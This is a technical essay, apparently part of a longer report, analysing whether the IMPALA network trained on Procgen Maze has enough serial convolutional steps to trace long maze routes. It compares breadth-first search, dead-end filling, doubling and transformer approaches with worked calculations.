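For the corners of the largest maze, $d$ is about 17. Setting $A = 1$ gives about 32 links, or 63 moves, and setting $A = 2$ gives about 127 moves (own arithmetic). A typical corner-to-corner route might therefore take 60 to 130 moves, but this is a rough guess because the formula is used outside its proper range. Even the low end is nearly five times the network's thirteen serial steps. The argument about those steps doesn't depend on the guess, since the minimum of 48 moves already exceeds thirteen.

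### Measuring the distribution

No one appears to have published the distribution of path lengths in Procgen mazes. Cobbe and colleagues describe how the generator works but give no path lengths. Mini and colleagues counted the moves from a fork to the cheese in about 5,000 mazes to help predict where the mouse would go. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) plots a distribution of shortest path lengths, but for mazes from a different generator.

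Measuring it would take little computing time:

1. Choose the levels. The options `start_level` and `num_levels` fix which random seeds the game uses, and the difficulty should match the network's training.
2. Extract the grid of walls from each level. The software can return the complete state of a game, and anyone who compiles it from source can add code that passes the grid to Python. Reading the walls off the 64×64 picture is possible but awkward.
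3. Run one breadth-first search outwards from the cheese, which covers the start and every other position of the mouse.
4. Check the maze. The search should reach every open square, and their number should match the table above.
5. Report the median, the spread and the share of routes longer than thirteen moves, separately for each maze size.

With 12,000 seeds there would be about 1,000 mazes of each size, enough to estimate any such share with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points (own arithmetic). *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) runs breadth-first search on each of its mazes and also counts the simple routes from start to goal. This count is a further check, because a tree maze should have exactly one such route.

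The distribution of path lengths for randomly placed cheese doesn't apply to the cheese network's training mazes. In a full-size training maze, the path to the cheese is at least 40 moves long, but randomly placed cheese can be next to the mouse. Anyone testing the cheese network would want both distributions.

### From the start and from the forks

In most successful games, the path to the cheese is longest at the start, and the mouse chooses again at every square as it gets closer. A network that could search only thirteen moves ahead might still use cues to reach the last part of the route, then choose correctly at every fork there. So the path length to the cheese matters from each fork as well as from the start.

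A fork, or junction, is an open square with three or four open neighbours. Every junction is a room, since a square between two rooms opens only onto those two. *Mazes for Programmers*, a handbook on maze generators, puts dead ends at around 30% of rooms for the Aldous-Broder and Wilson's generators (O'Reilly, *Dead Ends*) and notes that Kruskal's mazes are similar to theirs (O'Reilly, *Kruskal's (Randomized)*). If the 30% also holds for Kruskal's mazes, a full-size maze, with its 13×13 grid of rooms, has roughly 51 dead ends. In any tree the dead ends outnumber the junctions by at least two, so there would be at most about 49 junctions (own arithmetic).

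Most of those junctions lie off the correct route, so a mouse that makes no mistakes never visits them. A report of path lengths from junctions should therefore separate those on the route from the rest. It should also count the start as a junction when both of its exits are open, because the mouse has to choose there too.

Without memory, the network also has to determine from the picture which of a corridor's two directions leads to the cheese. Measuring path lengths from every open square would cover these positions. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) used the same approach for another purpose, listing every valid position in each maze, putting the mouse there and recording the result of each of the four moves.

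### Small mazes and the blind policy

Half of the twelve Procgen maze sizes are 13×13 or smaller, which lowers the average path length. The shortest possible route to the opposite corner averages 26 moves across the twelve sizes, compared with 48 in the largest maze. The average path length can therefore be low even if many mazes have routes too long for a thirteen-step search to find.

An average over moves gives large mazes more weight than an average over mazes does, because the mouse makes more moves in them. If it always walked the minimum route to the opposite corner, the six largest sizes, which are at least 15 squares wide, would account for half the mazes but 73% of the moves (own arithmetic). Most of the pictures it saw in training would therefore come from those sizes.

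Small mazes probably also explain much of the score of Cobbe and colleagues' blind policy, which was 4 points out of 10 on the hard setting and 5 on the easy one. If it had no memory, like their standard players, it received the same input before every move, so it chose with the same probabilities each time and moved in a random walk, perhaps one that favoured some directions. Such a walk can reach the cheese within 500 moves in a small maze, but rarely follows a long winding corridor to its end. A player that solved every maze up to 11×11 and none of the larger ones would win about four games in ten, since those are five sizes out of twelve. The blind policy itself must win some large mazes and lose some small ones, and its score at each size would have to be measured.

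Cobbe and colleagues correct for the blind score by rescaling. For Maze on the hard setting, the rescaled score is $(R-4)/(10-4)$, where $R$ is the average number of points, so a player that finds the cheese in 60% of mazes gets only a third. The rescaled score still combines mazes of all sizes, and the correction is based on randomly placed cheese. With the cheese near the top-right corner, the blind score could be quite different, because the cheese is farther away but always in the same direction.

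Comparing players only on full-size mazes would avoid most of these problems. *C-Procgen* (2023), a modified version of the benchmark, lets researchers adjust more than 200 settings across its sixteen games, including map dimensions. With the original software, a researcher can instead generate mazes of every size and keep only the largest.

### Other generators make other mazes

Many studies of maze-solving networks use mazes that look like Procgen's but come from a different algorithm. The paths in them can be several times longer or shorter than those in Procgen mazes.

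Depth-first generators, also known as recursive backtrackers, are the most common alternative. In the version that *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* describes, the algorithm repeatedly opens the wall to a random unvisited neighbour and moves there. When it gets stuck, it goes back to the last room that still has an unvisited neighbour. This makes long corridors. O'Reilly's *Longest Path*, from the same handbook, reports that the longest route in such a maze covers 50% of the grid on average. On Procgen's 13×13 rooms that would be about 167 moves, half of the maximum.

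The simplified Prim's generator is at the other extreme in the handbook, with longest routes that cover less than 10% of the grid. That figure can't hold for a Procgen maze, because the route between opposite corners of a 13×13 grid passes through at least 25 of the 169 rooms, or 15%. The handbook's figure must come from larger grids. For generators other than the depth-first kind, the share of rooms on the longest route tends to fall as the grid grows, so a percentage from one size is a poor guide to another.

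Wilson's algorithm makes every tree maze equally likely. Sweeney and Middleton used these trees, whose exponent is exactly 5/4, as their test. Across twelve rooms, an exponent of 1.25 gives routes about 8% longer than an exponent of 1.22 if the constants are equal (own arithmetic), so Wilson's mazes are a reasonable stand-in for Procgen's. *docs for maze-dataset v1.3.2*, the manual of a Python library for making such mazes, includes the algorithm alongside depth-first search and percolation.

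Percolation opens each link at random with a fixed probability, whether or not that closes a loop. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) combines it with a depth-first tree, keeping every link that appears in either. Each link added to the tree creates a loop, so some shortest routes become shorter and some pairs of squares have more than one route between them. A network that relies on a single route could fail on these mazes even when the cheese is close.

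Algorithms with the same name can make different kinds of maze. If each wall has one random weight, Prim's and Kruskal's algorithms produce exactly the same tree, because both find the minimum spanning tree. But the handbook's "True Prim's" produces about 50% more dead ends than Wilson's, while its Kruskal's mazes resemble Wilson's. Its version of Prim's therefore can't be assigning random weights to walls as Kruskal's algorithm requires.

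Maze sizes are also counted in different ways. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* uses a dataset in which a "9×9" maze has 5×5 rooms, which matches Procgen's way of counting. The software used to make its other mazes counts rooms instead, so a maze of size 9 would be 17 squares wide. The longest possible path is 48 moves under the first convention and 160 under the second.

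## Breadth-first search one layer at a time

In a full-size maze, the cheese can be 48 or more moves from the mouse. The simplest way to trace such a route with convolutions is to have each layer perform one round of breadth-first search, moving the wavefront forward by one square. Ringel and de Bem (2018) wrote down weights that do this in *Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks*.

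Their task is easier than Procgen Maze. Each square of an *L*×*L* picture is independently open with probability 0.593, and a second picture marks a 2×2 starting patch. The network only has to output whether a route connects that patch to the middle of the maze, without producing the route or choosing a move.

### The update rule

Let $I$ be the maze, with 1 for open floor and 0 for wall, and let $H_i$ be the map of marks after layer $i$, with values near 1 where the search has been. Each layer computes

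$$H_i = \sigma\left(K_{\rm hot} * H_{i-1} + K * I + b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where the star stands for a convolution. $K_{\rm hot}$ is a 3×3 window with the weight $\lambda$ at its centre and at the four positions above, below, left and right, and zeros in the corners. The maze gets a weight of $K = 5\lambda$ and the constant is $b = -5.5\lambda$, with $\lambda \approx 9.73$.

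If $m$ is the number of marks on a square and its four neighbours, and $o$ is 1 for open floor and 0 for wall, the input to $\sigma$ is simply $\lambda(m + 5o - 5.5)$. That leaves three cases (own arithmetic, with marks of exactly 0 or 1):

| Square | Marks on it and its four neighbours | Input to σ | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | any number, up to 5 | at most −4.9 | below 0.01 |
| Open | none | −4.9 | below 0.01 |
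| Open | one or more | at least 4.9 | above 0.99 |

A wall stays unmarked even if marks surround it, because five marks fall just short of the 5.5 needed. An open square contributes 5 by itself, so a single mark next to it is enough. The nine window positions and one maze value give 1,024 possible inputs, and the three cases cover all of them.

The marks in a real network are never exactly 0 or 1, which is why $\lambda$ has to be so large. An unmarked square holds a faint value, and in the middle of an open area five faint values add up. If $\lambda$ is below about 9.73, these values can reinforce each other until a false mark appears, which Ringel and de Bem call a bug. In one of their examples, a bug formed around layer 20 in a large open region and then spread exactly as a real search would, so a maze with no route could be classified as solvable. Corridors in Procgen are one square wide,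 so bugs of this kind should be rarer there.

With $d$ layers, the network labels every unsolvable maze correctly, but it recognises a solvable one only if the shortest path has $d$ moves or fewer. A single corridor can wind through a number of squares proportional to $L^2$, so a network that never fails needs a depth that grows as $L^2$. Ringel and de Bem estimate that a depth of about $L^{1.2}$ is enough for all but rare mazes of this random kind.

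The mouse also needs more than on/off marks, because once the search has passed, all the squares around the mouse carry the same mark and the order in which they got it is lost. *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (Earle, Togelius and colleagues, 2023) adds a channel that counts how many rounds ago the search reached each square. If the search starts at the cheese, the mouse should step to the neighbour with the highest count.

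### What training found

Although these weights exist, training won't necessarily produce them. Ringel and de Bem trained the same architecture from random starting weights, using 16 layers for 16×16 mazes and 32 layers for 32×32 mazes. They measured the error on a scale where the baseline was 50%.

At 16×16, with positive starting weights in both windows, three of seven runs learned a form of breadth-first search and reached an error of about 9%. Their marks spread in a checkerboard pattern instead of filling every square, and the remaining error occurs because this pattern sometimes skips the patch at the centre. When these weights could also be negative, none of fourteen runs of 500 passes through the data got below 44% error. Those networks relied on the fact that mazes with many walls near the centre are less often solvable, and they ignored the starting patch.

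At 32×32, every run produced a network that ignored part of the input in this way, regardless of the starting weights, learning rate or amount of data. Ringel and de Bem then built a dataset in which each maze appeared with five solvable and five unsolvable starting points, so that the networks could not predict solvability from the walls alone. The networks did worse on this dataset, and their accuracy stayed at 50%.

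They attribute this to how the two inputs enter the network, an explanation they support with numerical tests but do not prove. Every layer receives the maze again, while the starting patch enters only at the first layer and its signal has to survive all the others. While that signal is weak, strengthening it adds more noise from the maze than information about the start, so training weakens it again. The problem gets worse with depth. IMPALA may suffer less from it, since its skip connections carry information about the cheese forward along with the walls. But IMPALA gets only a reward at the end of a game, whereas Ringel and de Bem gave their networks the right answer for every maze.

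### How many steps IMPALA has

IMPALA uses rectifiers instead of $\sigma$, but the rule carries over. In the hand-built network of Earle and colleagues, each square adds up the marks on itself and its four neighbours and subtracts 6 if it is a wall. Six is enough because the sum can't exceed five marks plus one for the source itself. If $s$ is the total, the new mark is

$$\min(1, \max(0, s)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1),$$

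where ReLU is the rectifier. One convolution can write $s$ and $s-1$ into two channels, the rectifier clips both, and the next convolution subtracts one from the other while it adds up neighbours for the following round.

A residual block can take two of these steps if it writes each result into empty channels. In OpenAI's code for the network, *models.py*, each block applies a rectifier, a convolution, a second rectifier and a second convolution, then adds the block's input. The first convolution computes one step, and the second rectifier clips the result. The second convolution computes the next step, and the rectifier that opens the next block clips that result. After the last block, the rectifier that follows the flattening does this. The results need empty channels because the addition would otherwise add old marks to new ones. The standard network has 16 or 32 channels, and the search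 needs only a few, including one for the walls that the skip connection passes along unchanged.

The six residual blocks give twelve steps. The network's first convolution and the pool after it give one more, for the thirteen serial steps counted earlier. The opening convolutions of blocks 2 and 3 add none, because each merges with the convolution before it.

Such a merged pair reads marks two units away, but it doesn't count as two search steps because it can't check the wall in between. Suppose there is a mark two units to the left or right, and a wall directly to the left or right. The unit should switch on if the mark and the wall are on opposite sides and stay off if they are on the same side. The weighted sums for the two cases that should switch on add up to the same total as those for the two that shouldn't, so no choice of weights and threshold separates them (own argument). Using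 a separate channel for each side gets around this, but the network then no longer does one search step per layer.

A pool also takes the largest value in a 3×3 window, so it spreads a mark one unit in every direction, through walls as well as along corridors. Counting every convolution and every pool as a step gives 18, the highest defensible count, but only 13 of those steps can check for walls.

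The first step is hardly available for searching, because IMPALA must first find the mouse, the cheese and the walls in a colour image, whereas Ringel and de Bem give their network a clean map of the walls with the start marked. Trained networks may also leave some of their early capacity unused. Trumpp and colleagues found that a large share of the neurons in the second convolutional layer give almost no output after training on Procgen. A search would have to begin in that layer, the first on the 32×32 map. The result is for the benchmark as a whole, so Maze could be an exception.

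### Two moves at a bend

The corner weights are zero in both hand-built networks because diagonal moves are illegal. In a random maze, two open squares that touch only at a corner may have no short route between them, and a mark that spread diagonally from one to the other would be wrong.

In Procgen mazes, every open square is either a room or a link between two neighbouring rooms. The squares diagonally next to a room are always wall, so two open squares that touch at a corner must both be links. They lead into the same room, which puts them exactly two moves apart. A 3×3 window with positive corner weights can therefore carry a mark from one link to the other in a single step, skipping the room where the corridor bends, and this step is always correct (own argument).

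A route with $\ell$ moves and $b$ bends then takes $\ell - b$ steps. A straight corridor still takes one step per move. In a staircase that turns at every room, every step except the first and last covers two moves.

In the 5×5 maze used earlier, a search that starts from the cheese gives these numbers:

```
moves from the cheese      steps with the corners in use

10   9   8   9  10          7   6   6   6   7
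 #   #   7   #   #          #   #   5   #   #
 8   7   6   #   0          5   4   4   #   0
 9   #   5   #   1          5   #   3   #   1
10   #   4   3   2          6   #   3   2   2
```

The mouse, at the bottom left, is ten moves from the cheese, but the route has four bends, so six steps are enough.

Earle and colleagues also trained networks without corner weights from the start. These had four ninths fewer weights than the full versions and did about as well. Their mazes have randomly placed walls, where diagonals are unreliable, so the result doesn't show that a network trained on Procgen would leave the corners unused.

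### What pooling does to the wavefront

So far each unit has stood for one square. In IMPALA this is never quite true, since a square of the hard setting is 2.56 pixels wide and the stride doubles at every pool (own arithmetic):

| Map | Distance between units, in squares | Serial steps | Straight corridor covered in those steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 squares |
| 32×32 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.1 squares |
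| 16×16 | 1.6 | 4 | 6.3 squares |
| 8×8 | 3.1 | 4 | 12.5 squares |

The wavefront moves faster after each pooling layer and covers more than half of its total distance in the last four steps. But the search is only correct if the network can tell each wall from the corridor beside it, and pooling makes that harder.

On the 32×32 map there are slightly more units than squares, so every square has at least one unit of its own and the search can run as described. However, the first pool's window is three pixels wide, which is wider than a square. A channel that responds to floor will therefore also respond at many of the adjacent walls, and one that responds to walls will make corridors look blocked. The network has to combine several channels to recover an accurate map of the maze.

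On the 16×16 map, each unit covers about one and a half squares in each direction, so a wall one square thick no longer has its own unit. Mini and colleagues, who edited single values on this map to redirect the mouse, had to stretch the 16×16 positions over the 25×25 grid to match each position to a place in the maze. A search is still possible at this resolution, but not with the simple rule. A full-size maze has 13 rooms along each side, so 16 units per side are enough to give every room its own unit. Each of these units would have to record in separate channels which of its room's four links are open, and use a neighbour's mark only if the link on that side is open.

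The 8×8 maps have 64 units for 169 rooms, or two to three rooms per unit. A single mark can't show which of those rooms the search has reached, so each step would have to work out a small piece of the maze at once, for every possible wall pattern in it.

A search that keeps walls in their own units can therefore cover about three squares of straight corridor on the 32×32 map, and fewer than ten in total if it can switch to rooms on the 16×16 map. In the easy setting, if the grid is 15 squares across, walls keep their own units until the third pool, but the eight steps on the two middle maps cover fewer than six squares (own arithmetic).

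### One route through the layers

This example assumes that the 5×5 maze is in the top-left corner of a full-size picture and that the first convolution and pool identify the cheese and the walls. The second to fifth serial steps then run on the 32×32 map. The second step moves the mark one square down from the cheese. The third takes it around the bottom-right corner, the fourth into the middle corridor, and the fifth past the fork to the square on its left. The mark has then covered seven of the ten moves, and two more steps would cover the rest.

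The second pool comes first. One unit of the new 16×16 map pools over a window that includes the mouse's square, the wall to its right and the bottom of the middle corridor. The search has already visited that corridor, so the unit switches on (own calculation, with padding on both sides of the pools). This marks the mouse as reached, although the real wavefront is still three moves away on the other side of a wall.

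If we wall up the square to the left of the fork and open the one at the left end of the second row instead, the mouse has to go over the top, and the route to the cheese grows from 10 moves to 14. The unit still switches on. When the mouse reaches the first corner, two squares above its start, it should turn right in the first maze and keep going up in the second, and this mark doesn't help choose between these moves. Other channels might help, if training had found a use for them. The plain search, with a single kind of mark, goes wrong after three of the route's four bends.

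### Which mazes are small enough?

A generous estimate of how far the plain search could get assumes that pooling does no harm, with one unit for each square from start to finish, and that the search uses the corners of the window. The table gives the number of steps for the shortest possible routes to the opposite corner of the maze, and for a corridor that snakes through every room (own arithmetic).

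| Maze size | Shortest possible corner route, in moves | Steps if it turns at every room | Steps if it turns once | Steps for a snake through every room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5×5 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 7×7 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 24 |
| 9×9 | 16 | 9 | 15 | 40 |
| 11×11 | 20 | 11 | 19 | 60 |
| 13×13 | 24 | 13 | 23 | 84 |
| 15×15 | 28 | 15 | 27 | 112 |
| 17×17 | 32 | 17 | 31 | 144 |
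| 19×19 | 36 | 19 | 35 | 180 |
| 21×21 | 40 | 21 | 39 | 220 |
| 23×23 | 44 | 23 | 43 | 264 |
| 25×25 | 48 | 25 | 47 | 312 |

Thirteen steps cover every route in a 5×5 maze. A route that runs along two edges with one turn fits in mazes up to 7×7, and a staircase, the best case, fits up to 13×13. At 15×15 and above, which is half of the sizes, no route to the opposite corner fits in thirteen steps.

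Counting every convolution and pool as a step raises the limits to 9×9 for the route with one turn and 17×17 for the staircase. The four largest sizes remain out of range. The largest maze is out of range even with the cheese in the nearest square of the top-right 5×5 region, because the route there takes at least 21 steps.

These routes have the minimum length, and most routes are longer. If a route in the largest maze has 60 moves, the low end of the earlier rough estimate, it can bend at most 29 times, so it needs at least 31 steps.

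Straight corridors are the slow case for this search, although the receptive field suggests the opposite. Opposite corners of the largest maze are 24 squares apart in each direction, and the receptive field reaches 27, so in one forward pass a unit near the mouse can depend on the cheese and every wall between them. But checking those walls one after another takes at least 25 steps even on the most favourable route, and the network has only thirteen steps.

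The budget is also smaller once pooling is included. The generous table, which leaves out pooling, allows thirteen squares of straight corridor. The real maps allow three, or nearly ten if the search is over rooms.

### Networks with steps to spare

The shortage of steps is particular to IMPALA. Convolutions suit breadth-first search well, and networks with enough of them learn to do it.

A neural cellular automaton is a single convolutional layer that runs repeatedly on its own output, without pooling. Earle and colleagues built one by hand and trained others on 10,000 mazes of 16×16 squares to reproduce the correct path. Their networks ran for 32 steps, though the average path had only about nine moves. The automata received the maze again at every step, as in Ringel and de Bem's design.

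With 48 channels and only 22,464 weights, the automaton reproduced the path perfectly in 97% of new mazes. Fully connected layers with 16 million weights learned much of their training data but got only 3% of new mazes right. The automaton also worked on 32×32 mazes, scoring 89 on a scale from 0 for a blank answer to 100 for a perfect one. An evolutionary procedure then made the training mazes progressively harder, raising their average path length to about 24 moves. Training on these mazes raised the score of 128-channel automata on the 32×32 mazes from 90 to 97.

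Training was unreliable here too. In the version that applied the same weights at every step, all five runs succeeded with 48 channels, but the average and spread for 128 channels suggest that only two of five did. The successful networks' search differed somewhat from the hand-built one. Activity spread outwards from both ends of the route, fading with distance, then strengthened in the squares that connected the two ends and died away elsewhere.

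Those networks were shown the right path during training. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned from reward alone, as the maze network did. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The network is recurrent, so it carries its internal state from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs three convolutional layers three times, which makes nine layers in sequence, and its maps keep one unit for each square throughout.

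Its plan is visible in what Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels. A high value at a square in the "right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right, and other channels cover the other directions. Resetting the 59 path channels to zero, which erased what they had stored from earlier moves, cut the share of solved puzzles by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by about 10%.

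The weights between these channels extend a path one square at a time in its current direction, and weaker weights let it turn. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits a dead end, the walls put negative values into the channels. These values travel back along the path and erase it, so another branch can take over. Four more networks trained from different starting weights had the same structure.

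An experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues shows how much this resembles a wavefront. The network normally chooses the shorter of two routes, and they suspected that it does so only because the shorter route connects first. They started the network with two partial plans, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

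The measured speed is well below one square per layer. On a 20×20 level, the plans extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves, during which the network runs 36 layers. That is between a fifth and just over a quarter of a square per layer (own arithmetic). If IMPALA's convolutions extended a plan at the same speed, thirteen steps would add about three squares. This comparison is crude because the two designs differ in many ways, but it suggests that the limits in the table above are hard to reach in practice.

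The network's plans also died out after 10 to 15 squares on levels much larger than the 10×10 ones it trained on. It solved a zig-zag level at sizes up to 15×15 but failed at larger ones. Strengthening the weights that maintain its internal state by a factor of 1.2 extended this to 25×25. Larger factors made the network brittle, and on one 40×40 level its plan went round in a loop.

A recurrent network can make up for slow progress per layer by computing over more time steps, and the one Taufeeque and colleagues studied often pauses for a few steps before it acts. The maze network has no memory, so it gains nothing from pausing. Taufeeque and colleagues also warn that a convolutional network with residual blocks may have learned a different algorithm from the one they found, and IMPALA is that kind of network.

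## Methods that need fewer layers

IMPALA can't trace the routes of a large maze with a search that advances one square per layer, because it has thirteen serial steps and the cheese is often 40 or more moves away. That limit applies only to this kind of search. Earle and colleagues suggest that extra channels could do some of the work of extra layers, and several known maze-solving methods use channels this way. Whether IMPALA could use these methods depends on how many steps they take, how many values they store, and whether a 3×3 convolution, which reads only neighbouring units, can carry them out.

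### Searching from both ends

If a search starts from the mouse and the cheese at the same time, the two wavefronts meet in the middle of the route, so a 40-move route takes 20 rounds instead of 40. The hand-built network of Earle and colleagues searches this way, with a separate set of marks for each end, and needs only a few extra channels.

The mouse still has to learn which way to go, and the meeting point may be 20 moves away. Earle and colleagues' network traces the route back from the meeting point, one square per round. The mouse would then wait another 20 rounds before its first move, which cancels the saving in rounds.

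A network that needs only the next move can avoid the return trip by labelling the mouse's marks with the direction of its first step. Each of the four directions gets its own channel, and marks stay in their channel as they spread. If marks can't pass back through the mouse's square, only one label can reach any given square of a tree maze. Where the cheese's marks meet marks labelled "up", the right move is up. Detecting the overlap takes one more serial step, and the fully connected layer can read off the label wherever the marks met, because it takes input from the whole picture (own argument).

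With twelve steps for spreading and one for comparing, the two-ended search covers 24 moves, nearly twice the budget of the one-ended search. The shortest route to the top-right region of a full-size maze fits only if it bends often. If it bends at every room, it takes 21 steps, or 11 from each end. A 60-move route takes at least 31 steps, or at least 16 from each end, which is more than the twelve available. These figures assume one unit per square throughout. On IMPALA's actual feature maps, a one-ended search covers fewer than ten squares of straight corridor, so a two-ended search covers fewer than twenty.

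Training can produce this kind of search. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied builds its paths from both ends. Its first layers give the search a head start by marking a few squares around each box and target directly from the picture. Other channels pick the next move at the player's square, and a further group copies that move to every square of the map, where the final layers can use it. By changing the values in this last group, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the player's move in 99.7% of cases.

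### Filling dead ends

Dead-end filling removes the wrong turnings and leaves the route. In each round, every open square with only one open neighbour becomes wall, unless the mouse or the cheese is on it. This can turn the next square into a dead end, which closes in the following round, so side branches shrink from their tips. In a tree maze the process stops when only the route is left. The 5×5 maze from earlier takes four rounds:

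```
maze              round in which filling closes the square

. . . . .          1   2   3   2   1
# # . # #          #   #   4   #   #
. . . # C          .   .   .   #   C
. # . # .          .   #   .   #   .
M # . . .          M   #   .   .   .
```

One round fits into one serial step. Let $o$ be 1 for open floor and 0 for wall, let $n$ be the number of open neighbours, and let $e$ be 1 if the mouse or the cheese is on the square. The new value of the square is

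$$s = n + 4o + e - 5,$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1 by the same pair of rectifiers as in the breadth-first search. A wall has at most four open neighbours, so its $s$ is at most −1. An ordinary dead end gets exactly 0 and closes. Any other open square gets at least 1 and stays open (own construction).

The number of rounds equals the distance from the route to the open square farthest from it, regardless of the route's length. A corridor that snakes through every room is the worst case for breadth-first search, with 336 moves, but filling needs no rounds because there are no side branches. If the route instead runs up the left edge and along the top, and a single side corridor snakes through the other 144 rooms, the route is only 48 moves long but filling takes 288 rounds (own arithmetic).

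Typical mazes lie between these extremes. A full-size maze has 168 links and, by the earlier estimate, about 51 dead ends and at most 49 junctions. The links therefore form at most 99 stretches of corridor, with an average length of at least 1.7 links, or about 3.4 moves (own arithmetic). Many small dead ends would so close within a few rounds, but a branch with side branches closes only after all of them have closed.

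To choose the next move, the network only has to close the wrong branches at the mouse's square. But the way back is also a wrong branch, and it gets longer as the mouse walks. After 20 moves, the square behind the mouse takes at least 20 rounds to close. IMPALA has no memory of where the mouse came from, so it can't simply avoid turning back.

Searching and filling complement each other here, because a choice is settled as soon as a search finds the cheese or all the wrong ways have closed. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, measure the difficulty of a search problem in this way. Their "lookahead" is

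$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\},$$

where $P$ is the path from the start to the goal and the $S_i$ are the other paths that leave the start. If the mouse is at the fork in the 5×5 maze, the cheese is six moves away, but both wrong branches are only four squares deep, so the lookahead is 4.

Suppose IMPALA ran both methods in separate channels, with one unit per square, and kept its last step for reading off the result. Filling could rule out the way back for the first twelve moves, and the two-ended search could find the cheese from 24 moves away. Together they would determine every move on a route of up to about 37 moves, if the side branches near the start are short (own arithmetic). The shortest route to the top-right region of a full-size maze is 40 moves long, so even under these generous assumptions, the two methods fall just short of the easiest full-size case unless they also use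 the shortcut at bends.

Dead-end filling relies on the maze being a tree. Every square of a loop has at least two open neighbours, so filling never closes off the loop. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, by Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, reports a recurrent network that fails in the same way on mazes with loops.

### Doubling the distance

Both of these methods extend or shorten a path by about one square per round. Doubling joins whole stretches of path. Let $R_d(i,j)$ be true if room $j$ is at most $d$ links from room $i$. Two rooms are at most $2d$ links apart exactly when some room $k$ lies within $d$ links of both:

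$$R_{2d}(i,j) = \bigvee_k \big(R_d(i,k) \wedge R_d(k,j)\big).$$

The walls determine $R_1$, and each round doubles the distance covered. The maze has 169 rooms, so no two are more than 168 links apart. Since $2^8 = 256$, eight rounds cover every possible route.

Chen, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Near-optimal small-depth lower bounds for small distance connectivity*, describe doubling as a standard construction for logic circuits. Each round takes a layer of AND gates and a layer of OR gates, so eight rounds take sixteen layers. Rectifiers can do a round in one serial step, because $\min(a,b) = a - \max(0, a-b)$, which is positive only if both numbers are, can replace the AND, and a plain sum can replace the OR (own argument). In terms of depth, then, the eight rounds fit within IMPALA's thirteen steps.

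To choose a move, the network would treat the mouse's square as wall and check which of its neighbours still connects to the cheese.

The difficulty is width, since there are $169 \times 168 / 2 = 14{,}196$ pairs of rooms. A table with one value per pair would fit on the cheese network's 16×16 maps, which have 128 channels and, by Mini and colleagues' count, 32,768 activations. It wouldn't fit on that network's 8×8 maps or on the standard network's 16×16 maps, both of which have 8,192 activations (own arithmetic).

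Even where the table fits, the network has too few activations for the calculation. For each pair, one round must consider the other 167 rooms as possible midpoints. That makes about 2.4 million minima, each with its own rectifier, which is 72 times the number of activations on the cheese network's 16×16 maps.

A tree maze allows a much smaller table. Allender, Mix Barrington and colleagues formalise the right-hand rule, in which a walker keeps one hand on the wall, in *Grid Graph Reachability Problems*. The walker's next move depends only on the walls immediately around it. In a tree maze, the tour follows every link once in each direction, which takes 336 steps. The network could store, for each step, where the tour will be $d$ steps later, and double $d$ by looking up the entry stored at that place. Nine doublings cover the whole tour, with 336 entries instead of 14,196 pairs. If the tour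 leaves the mouse by one exit and reaches the cheese before returning to the mouse, that exit is the right one (own argument).

Convolutions are badly suited to this lookup because their weights fix in advance which units each unit reads, while the place to read from depends on the maze and may be on the far side of the picture. The table of pairs has the same problem. If the unit at each room holds that room's row of the table, the midpoint can be up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 rooms away in the first four rounds, and up to 12 rooms away in each of the other four, since the grid is only 13 rooms wide. These distances add up to 63 rooms, or 126 squares, while the whole stack of convolutions and pools reaches 27 squares (own arithmetic).

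### Doubling in transformers

Transformers, the networks used in language models, don't have this restriction. Their attention layers use the data to determine which other positions each position takes information from.

Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on a task much like the mouse's. The input was a list of one-way connections between numbered points, along with a start and a goal, and the network had to output only the next point toward the goal. Their main model had six layers and handled up to 41 points. They changed its attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer, then altered the input to find what information each important operation used.

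In the trained models, each point's position stored the set of points reachable from it. Each layer merged that set with the one stored for a point at its edge, so the sets could double in size with each layer. The models didn't always merge the largest sets available, probably because they had more layers than the training graphs required. A model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also handled lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not longer ones.

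Attention can more than double the distance covered with each layer. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer in which each layer multiplies three copies of its table and so triples the distance. They proved that $L$ layers can decide which points are connected in every graph whose longest shortest path is at most $3^L$. They also proved that, if the weights are not negative, the network fails on some graph where that path is one step longer. Five such layers would cover the 168 links of the longest possible Procgen route, since $3^5 = 243$.

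These results show that networks trained in the ordinary way can learn to join stretches of path, but a convolutional network might not, because joining them relies on a kind of reading that convolutions lack.

### Summaries of blocks

A method that merges only neighbouring regions suits convolutions better. It divides the maze into square blocks of rooms and, for each block, keeps a summary of only which exits connect to each other inside it. It then merges neighbouring blocks in pairs, computing each larger block's summary from the two smaller summaries and the links between the blocks. The summary for the block with the cheese also includes which exits lead to the cheese, and the summary for the block with the mouse includes which exits each possible first step leads to. Once a single block covers the maze, its summary gives the next move.

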